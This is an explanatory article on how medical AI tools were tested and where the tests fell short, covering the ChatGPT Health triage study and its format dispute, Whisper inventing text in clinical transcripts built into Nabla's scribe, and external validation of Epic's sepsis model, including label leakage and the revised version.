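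The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood test results. They tested each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether somebody had commented on the symptoms (for example, a friend who said they were nothing serious). This produced 960 responses.

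Every prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

| Letter | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home |
| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours |
| D | Go to the emergency room now |

The prompt also required an explanation of up to 150 words and a confidence score. The model had to rely only on the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had assigned the correct letters using clinical guidelines. They accepted two neighboring letters for half the vignettes and only one for the rest.

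On vignettes with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the two middle levels of urgency, with 93.0% for B and 76.9% for C. It was right on 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of cases that a patient could monitor at home. When it was wrong about the home-monitoring cases, it always recommended more urgent care than necessary (over-triage), usually by one level, but never the emergency room.

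Some of that over-triage was arguably sensible. For one patient with a sore throat, the physicians set A as the correct answer both with and without a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. ChatGPT Health chose A every time when given the test result. Without it, ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses, typically because someone should check for strep. Staying at home was clearly safe only with the negative test.

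### Four vignettes about two conditions

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct answer, and they described two patients. One had worsening asthma and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplement that Ramaswamy and colleagues published gives the count for each:

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
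| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers included.

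Sixteen variants of a vignette also provide much less evidence than 16 different patients, since a model tends to answer them alike. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent responses as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number per vignette, and *ρ* measures how similar the responses to one vignette are, with 1 meaning identical. Here *n* is 64, *m* is 16, and the counts in the table give a *ρ* of about 0.62. The result is roughly six independent responses. If three of six independent emergencies went wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Even this is generous, because the two asthma vignettes describe the same patient.

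In the review file for the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one of the journal's reviewers similarly objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its output. The reviewer had also asked about the small number of emergencies, which led the researchers to add the four textbook cases.

The asthma errors are still worrying. In the version of the case that included measurements, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. One ChatGPT Health response called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The error occurred in 13 of 16 attempts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even if it is only one kind of error.

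The variations revealed little else. In cases with two acceptable letters, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changed answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

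### The crisis banner

Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested the banner that ChatGPT Health displays to direct people to a suicide helpline. They wrote 14 vignettes based on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts and collected 224 responses. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had been thinking about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, although the danger was the same. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes.

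The researchers concluded that the banner was "inverted" relative to risk, appearing more reliably for people who had not identified a method. Their counts only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger, and a helpline banner that disappears when someone adds a blood test is a serious fault. This finding also doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the letters, because it is based only on whether the banner appeared.

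### How the answer format changes the score

The main dispute about the 52% figure was over the letters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to find out how much the rate depended on the exam-style prompt. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

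For the first study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios with help from LLMs. Five models got 63.6% right with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when they received ordinary messages and could answer freely. The difference was largest in an asthma case, which the researchers tested 25 times per model in each format with the same medical content. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times in the exam format and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and both did so all 25 times in free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

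An early version of the paper reported only this study and attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability". That claim was too strong, because the comparison of ordinary messages with the exam-style prompt changed several things at once and the scenarios differed from the original ones. The ketoacidosis patient, for example, was much more obviously ill than in the original.

In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes, using the standard patient (a white man with no comment from a friend and no obstacle to care). The models saw the vignettes in their original wording and rewritten as a patient might put them, with the same facts. For each wording, the models answered either with a letter or in free text, and two LLMs converted the free-text answers into letters.

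| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. The researchers acknowledge that their earlier claim does not hold in general and changed the title.

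Part of the problem is that the scale has no letter for "today". For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not check. This advice is more urgent than C, "within 24 to 48 hours", but less urgent than D, and the LLM judges often scored it as C. Every free-text answer on these four vignettes that was not scored D was scored C.

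About 60% of all free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% included a question for the patient. The model could revise its advice after the patient replied, so scoring the first message as a final answer measures only part of what a chatbot does.

The dispute over whether the same-day advice was safe is partly medical. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team considered the advice appropriate in two sampled answers and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. Ramaswamy and his colleagues argue that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. The physicians who set the original answers were also authors on Ramaswamy's paper, so neither side had an independent reviewer. Fraile Navarro's physician also reviewed only a small sample.

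The exam-style prompt alone did not cause the failure. With the same prompt that Ramaswamy used, all six models recommended the emergency room for the asthma patient whose case included measurements in 12 out of 12 attempts. ChatGPT Health got the standard version of that vignette wrong, along with 12 of the 15 other versions. According to the researchers' log, it was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the later study. The prompt may have affected that model more than others, as it affected GPT-5.2 more than Claude in the first study.

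ChatGPT Health made one error on the standard versions of the four emergency vignettes. This 25% error rate, though based on only four answers, is the figure most comparable to the other models' 16.7%. Comparing 16.7% with the headline figure of 52% would mix a difference between models with a difference between versions of the vignettes. On all 60 standard vignettes, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, almost the same as the six-model average.

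### OpenAI's reply and the wider release

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations where patients can answer follow-up questions and add context. The company added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. It also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

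The objection about conversations is reasonable, and Fraile Navarro's results support it. But conversation does not guarantee a better result. In Bean's trial, people could send as many messages as they liked and still did far worse than models given the whole scenario at once. To show that conversation solves the problem, OpenAI would need to measure what users decide after talking to the chatbot.

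In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had received in May, was better at recognizing urgent cases and asking for missing context. These changes address the faults that the two Nature Medicine studies found, although the announcement does not mention either study. A panel of physicians rated the model's answers above those that other physicians wrote without AI. OpenAI also wrote that the share of health answers flagged for possible factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

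On July 23, OpenAI began opening Health to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says physicians tested it extensively before this release. Paying users also got a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With permission, ChatGPT can now use a person's connected health records in any conversation, because more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the separate health section. A safety test confined to that section, like the one in January, would have missed most of the health advice that even these testers received.

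OpenAI did more before the July release than before many of the launches described so far, and the gradual expansion gave it time to learn from early users. But neither announcement reports how often people chose the right care after using the product. The January error rates are out of date, and the newer figures mostly measure answer quality.

### What each design can establish

Bean and colleagues assigned participants at random, so they could conclude that using a chatbot caused the difference between their groups. Of the three studies, theirs gives the best evidence on whether chatbots help people make decisions, but it covers ten acted scenarios and three old models. It cannot show what happens to real patients. Finding that out requires trials like those researchers have run for medical imaging.

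A vignette test like Ramaswamy's is much faster and can show that a particular product makes a particular mistake. The asthma errors and the missing banners are useful findings because OpenAI could try to reproduce and fix them. To estimate how often a product misses emergencies, a test would need dozens of different emergencies, in proportions close to those users bring; more variants of the same four vignettes would add little.

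Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a safety score can depend heavily on the answer format. Their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. They propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receives replies written in advance. Every model could get the same facts, but only by asking for them. This would measure how well a model questions a patient without relying on another LLM to play the patient.

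It would still leave out the user's final decision, where Bean's participants lost the most. A trial could test that by giving randomly chosen participants the current version of ChatGPT Health and including the asthma and ketoacidosis cases among the scenarios. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each would cost about £2,900, though the doctors' and researchers' time would cost far more.

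## Whisper: a research model built into medical transcription

Doctors use AI scribes to transcribe consultations and draft notes for patients' records. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, built its scribe on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Whisper is usually accurate, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke.

OpenAI published Whisper's code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could download it and build it into a product. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI intended it mainly for research and warned that it might transcribe words nobody had said. OpenAI's *Model Card* for Whisper recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in a particular setting before deploying it there. These recommendations aren't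 binding, and OpenAI's *Whisper* page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the research paper on Whisper, made it sound closer to a finished product. The goal was a system that works reliably without adjustment for each new kind of recording, and the paper reported that Whisper's accuracy approached that of humans. By October 2024 Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms, and developers had downloaded one version over 4.2 million times in a month.

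### How Whisper invents a sentence

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that came with transcripts on the internet, cut into 30-second pieces. One half of the model converts the sound into numbers. The other half writes the transcript one small piece of text at a time, and the probability it gives to a whole transcript is

*p*(text | audio) = Π *p*(*yₜ* | *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*, audio),

where *yₜ* is the next piece of text and Π means multiplying over all the pieces. Each choice depends on the sound and on the text so far. When someone speaks clearly, the sound mostly settles the choice. During a pause it settles very little, so the model may continue with whatever tends to come next in the transcripts it learned from. Radford and colleagues call this half of Whisper an "audio-conditional language model", and it can hallucinate as other language models do.

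OpenAI saw a mild form of this during development. Whisper tended to guess speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many online transcripts include them. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training it further on transcripts without names. OpenAI also trained Whisper to output a special marker for segments without speech, but Whisper often writes text anyway. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later version, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of recordings, which fell to 27.3% after adjustments to the model's internal signals.

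People talk through most of a consultation, so the transcript should contain far less invented text than these tests produced. But a doctor may go quiet while examining a patient or reading a screen, and some patients need long pauses to find their words.

### The Careless Whisper study

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper on people who need such pauses. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 participants described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

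They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text usually differs from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and ran longer than the real speech, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

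The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text across the two runs. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful. The harmful text included violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and phrases that sounded like a video host or directed the reader to a website. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Whisper also added "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella, probably because so many online videos end that way.

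Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The difference remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. Pauses are a likely reason, since recordings of people with aphasia had no clear speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. But within the aphasia group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% versus 40.6%), so pauses alone don't predict where Whisper will fail.

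A later experiment provides more direct evidence. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) made small edits to some AphasiaBank recordings, such as adding seconds of silence at the end. Whisper then produced 85 hallucinations for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group, compared with 53 and 3 confirmed hallucinations without the edits.

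OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments that December, Whisper still invented text for only 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. Chance cannot explain most of the drop, because Whisper had invented text for 125 of the segments in both earlier runs. The researchers also ran the same segments through speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable made-up text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

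*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognizing whispered speech, tested several newer models on noise recordings that should produce no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, neither from OpenAI, each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings.

### Why the usual score hides the problem

Developers normally compare speech recognition systems by word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *I* + *D*) / *N*,

where *S*, *I* and *D* count the words that the system substituted, inserted and deleted, and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. The formula counts every wrong word equally. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can easily correct. A reader has no way to correct a fluent sentence about a drug that nobody mentioned.

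Rare invented sentences also barely change the average error rate. Suppose that 100 segments contain 1,600 spoken words and that a system makes 112 small mistakes, a word error rate of 7%. If it also invents one 16-word sentence, the rate rises to 8%. When Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services in October 2023, word error rates for the control group were between 6% and 9%, so 8% would not look unusual to a buyer. Whisper was among the better services for these speakers, but it was the only one in which the researchers found hallucinations.

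Word error rate is undefined for a recording with no speech, because *N* is zero. A benchmark scored only by word error rate therefore has to leave out such recordings, even though Whisper is most likely to invent text in them.

An error rate of 1% per sentence can be serious over a whole conversation. If each ten-second segment of a 15-minute visit had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention during the visit would be 1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%. This estimate is rough because real visits differ from AphasiaBank interviews and developers have changed the model for their products.

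### Nabla and the missing recordings

*OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation published in October 2024, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Engineers and researchers said they often found invented text, in one case in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. These accounts are less reliable than a systematic count. Schellmann also co-wrote the *Careless Whisper* study, so the two sources are not fully independent. Neither source measured how often Nabla's own product invented text.

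Two days later, Nabla (2024) replied that it knew Whisper's limitations and had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software splits each draft note into individual facts and uses an LLM to check each one against the transcript and what is known about the patient. The doctor then reviews the note soon after the visit.

The automatic check can catch claims that the note-writing model made up. It is much weaker at catching sentences that the speech model made up, because they are already in the transcript and will appear to support the note. The LLM might flag a sentence that contradicts the patient's history, but a plausible new symptom would probably pass.

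The remaining check is the doctor's memory. A doctor would surely question "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medication that Whisper invented in one research transcript, but might overlook a wrong dose or a denied symptom at the end of a long day. Someone in doubt could normally listen to the recording, but Nabla told the Associated Press that it erased the audio for data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

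Nabla has a serious reason for deleting recordings, since patients tell doctors things they would not want a company to store. Nabla lets clinicians keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allows it and the patient agrees. But deletion also weakens Nabla's statement that, over 9 million visits, users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue, because users can only report errors they notice, and errors are harder to notice without the recording.

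In a second post, Nabla (2024) reported running the 187 problem segments through its own model. Reviewers checked the output three times and found no hallucinations. This improved on the model Nabla started from, though OpenAI's updated Whisper had also handled 175 of the 187 correctly. The test is weaker evidence about errors on other recordings, because the segments were ones where a different model had failed. Even in a random sample, finding no hallucinations in 187 segments would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, slightly above the rate that caused concern about Whisper. None of the segments came from a medical visit. Nabla had millions of visits to sample from, and a few hundred recordings kept with patients' consent would have made a much better test.

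### What the trials of AI scribes measured

*NEJM AI* published the first two randomized controlled trials of scribes in late 2025, and both mainly measured the effect on doctors.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes for two months. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (plausible range 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX had no significant effect. Physicians used the tools in only about three in ten visits, so the effect may be larger in those visits. Burnout and workload scores also suggested an improvement with either tool.

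The trial relied on physicians to notice inaccuracies in the notes. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. These ratings cannot be converted into a number of errors per 100 notes, but they are still a warning because physicians considered the errors clinically significant.

The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, tested a scribe from the company Abridge. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 practitioners joined in three randomly assigned waves. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Professional fulfillment, the other main outcome, did not increase significantly, according to Consultant360.

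The Wisconsin team did more to examine the notes. An LLM graded 7,966 of them for accuracy, including whether they contained fabrications, and the average score was 4.44 out of 5. But if one note in 100 contained a dangerous fabrication and scored 1 instead of 4.44, the average would fall by only 0.03. Professional coders also found that notes written with the scribe matched the billing diagnoses better than notes written without it, but a note can support the right billing code and still contain an invented symptom.

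Larger studies without random assignment have mostly measured similar outcomes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied revenue, patient visits and denied insurance claims. Hospitals have good reasons to care about time and burnout, and their computer systems already record much of this information, but to find invented text, someone has to compare the note with a recording.

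A Veterans Health Administration study did start from recordings. UW Medicine reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote each one. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. NEJM Clinician explains that the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech in two, background noise in one and speakers wearing masks in another.

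The comparison was somewhat unfair to the scribes, because in practice a doctor edits the draft, and the clinicians in the study may have taken more care than they would between patients. It was also too small to measure rare inventions. The 11 scribes produced 55 notes across five visits, and if 1% of notes contained an invention, there would be a 58% chance of seeing none. A trial could settle whether scribes make the record better or worse by keeping the audio from a random sample of consenting patients, both with and without a scribe, and comparing it with the final notes. It would need the group without a scribe because doctors' own notes contain mistakes too.

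### Who should have tested it?

OpenAI responded to the investigation by saying that it takes the issue seriously and is working to reduce hallucinations. In a statement to The Verge, which techyes (2024) reproduces, it said that its usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its paid service, and that its documentation recommends against high-risk uses of the downloadable version. Nabla said that its model is no longer Whisper. Both points are accurate, but a hospital still has no published error rate for the product it is buying.

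OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains, whereas Microsoft, in its catalog entry for *openai-whisper-large*, only advises using it there "with caution". A doctor using a transcription product built on Whisper may never see either warning.

Before releasing Whisper, OpenAI could have run it on silence, music and background noise and published how often it produced text. This test needs no medical knowledge or human transcripts, because the correct output is always blank. OpenAI could not have tested a medical product that did not yet exist, and it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every use of a free model, but the test result would have been more useful to developers than a general warning. Other models may also inherit the fault, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts.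 However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that one of these, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

The company that sells a medical scribe is mainly responsible for testing it. Nabla chose the use that OpenAI had advised against, changed the model, and decided what happened to the recordings. Only Nabla could test the whole product, including the automatic checks, before doctors used it. Its retraining and human reviews suggest that it took the risk seriously, but it had published no error rate from real visits when it replied to the investigation.

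Hospitals can run their own tests, as the Wisconsin trial shows, but they don't control the software. In UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, Afshar compared scribes to new drugs, which need clinical trials to prove that they work. Unlike a drug's formula, however, a scribe can change after the trial, because the vendor can update it at any time. Afshar and Baumann warn that hospitals get no notice of updates and no guarantee that a scribe will work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Their team therefore checked every two weeks for sudden shifts in how practitioners used the tool and how long they spent on notes. These checks would have missed an update that made the scribe invent more text without affecting either measure.

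## The Epic sepsis warning system: wide use before independent testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 adults with it die in the hospital or leave for hospice care.

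Antibiotics and fluids work best against sepsis when they are started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are ambiguous, and doctors often can't be sure that a patient had sepsis until afterwards.

Software that monitors every patient's record could save lives if it spotted sepsis before the staff did. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model for this purpose in 2018. By June 2021, when the first independent test came out, 170 of Epic's customers were using the model in hundreds of hospitals.

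### From health record to alert

Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It calculates a new score every 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

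Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises sensitivity but produces more false alarms.

The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

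### The first independent test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. An external validation tests a finished system on data from a place that had no part in building it. The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded hospitalizations in which the model could have alerted staff, so its alerts had not influenced treatment.

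The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents and other data it had reported gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The published counts at Michigan's threshold of 6 give this table:

| | Score of 6 or higher | Lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
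| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and 12% of those flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have examined about eight patients for every case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* adds that staff who responded to every alert would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

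Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had received antibiotics in time without an alert. Only 183 had not, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whom doctors were late to treat. These 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, not 7% of those who had not received timely antibiotics, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* states. About 40% of the 1,709 cases that the model missed also went without timely antibiotics, so it flagged roughly a fifth of the patients whom doctors treated late. That is better than 7%, but still poor for a system meant to find patients whom doctors overlook.

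Frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to all alerts, including the correct ones. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those from the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43%. No test before 2020 could have included this distribution shift. The study did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct.

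### Two definitions of sepsis

To train a model to predict sepsis, developers must decide which past patients had it and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify the patients, and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh criticized both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. A model trained on these start times learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, but the patients who most need an alert are those whose doctors have not recognized it.

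The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, so both AUC figures may be accurate. The problem was construct validity, because a hospital reading Epic's figure would have assumed it described early detection of sepsis.

Differences between hospitals probably contributed too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several illnesses. Academic medical centers like Michigan's tend to have many such patients.

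### Inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion

The model's inputs caused a related problem, which researchers call label leakage. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record and can raise the patient's score. The resulting alert counts as a correct prediction in a test, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

To see how much it mattered, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then calculated the model's performance with progressively fewer of its scores:

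| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance before clinicians had acted. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

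Leakage cannot explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the patient's record contains less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no information about doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09 in the same comparison, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may be due to the harder task. But hospitals need warnings at this stage, whatever the reason for the poor performance.

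### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team checking many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have caught at most the same third of cases, and probably fewer, and could not have improved the AUC. Hospitals could not change the weights in this version, so tuning could do little to fix how badly the score ranked patients.

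Epic also disputed that the model was secret, since customers could see its formula, inputs and accuracy figures. Epic wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that it gave every health system a tool to check how well the model identified sepsis in its own patients. This is a fair defense against the charge that Epic hid the model from hospitals, but outside researchers and patients had no such access.

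Epic's best argument was that some hospitals had reported better results for patients. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Other improvements in care could also explain that link, but AJMC's *Using AI to improve sepsis-related outcomes* describes a five-month randomized test in which about 600 emergency patients received standard care with or without Epic's warning system. The alerts also went to pharmacists, and patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner.

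This result is compatible with a poor AUC, because an alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis can still help if it gets a pharmacist to prepare the drug faster. The test measured the alert and the pharmacists' response together, so a hospital that only turned on the alert could not expect the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

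### The revised model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of the two versions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran both on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained version 2 on its own past patients. To make the results comparable, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

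| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores generated before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The original model had failed this kind of test at Michigan.

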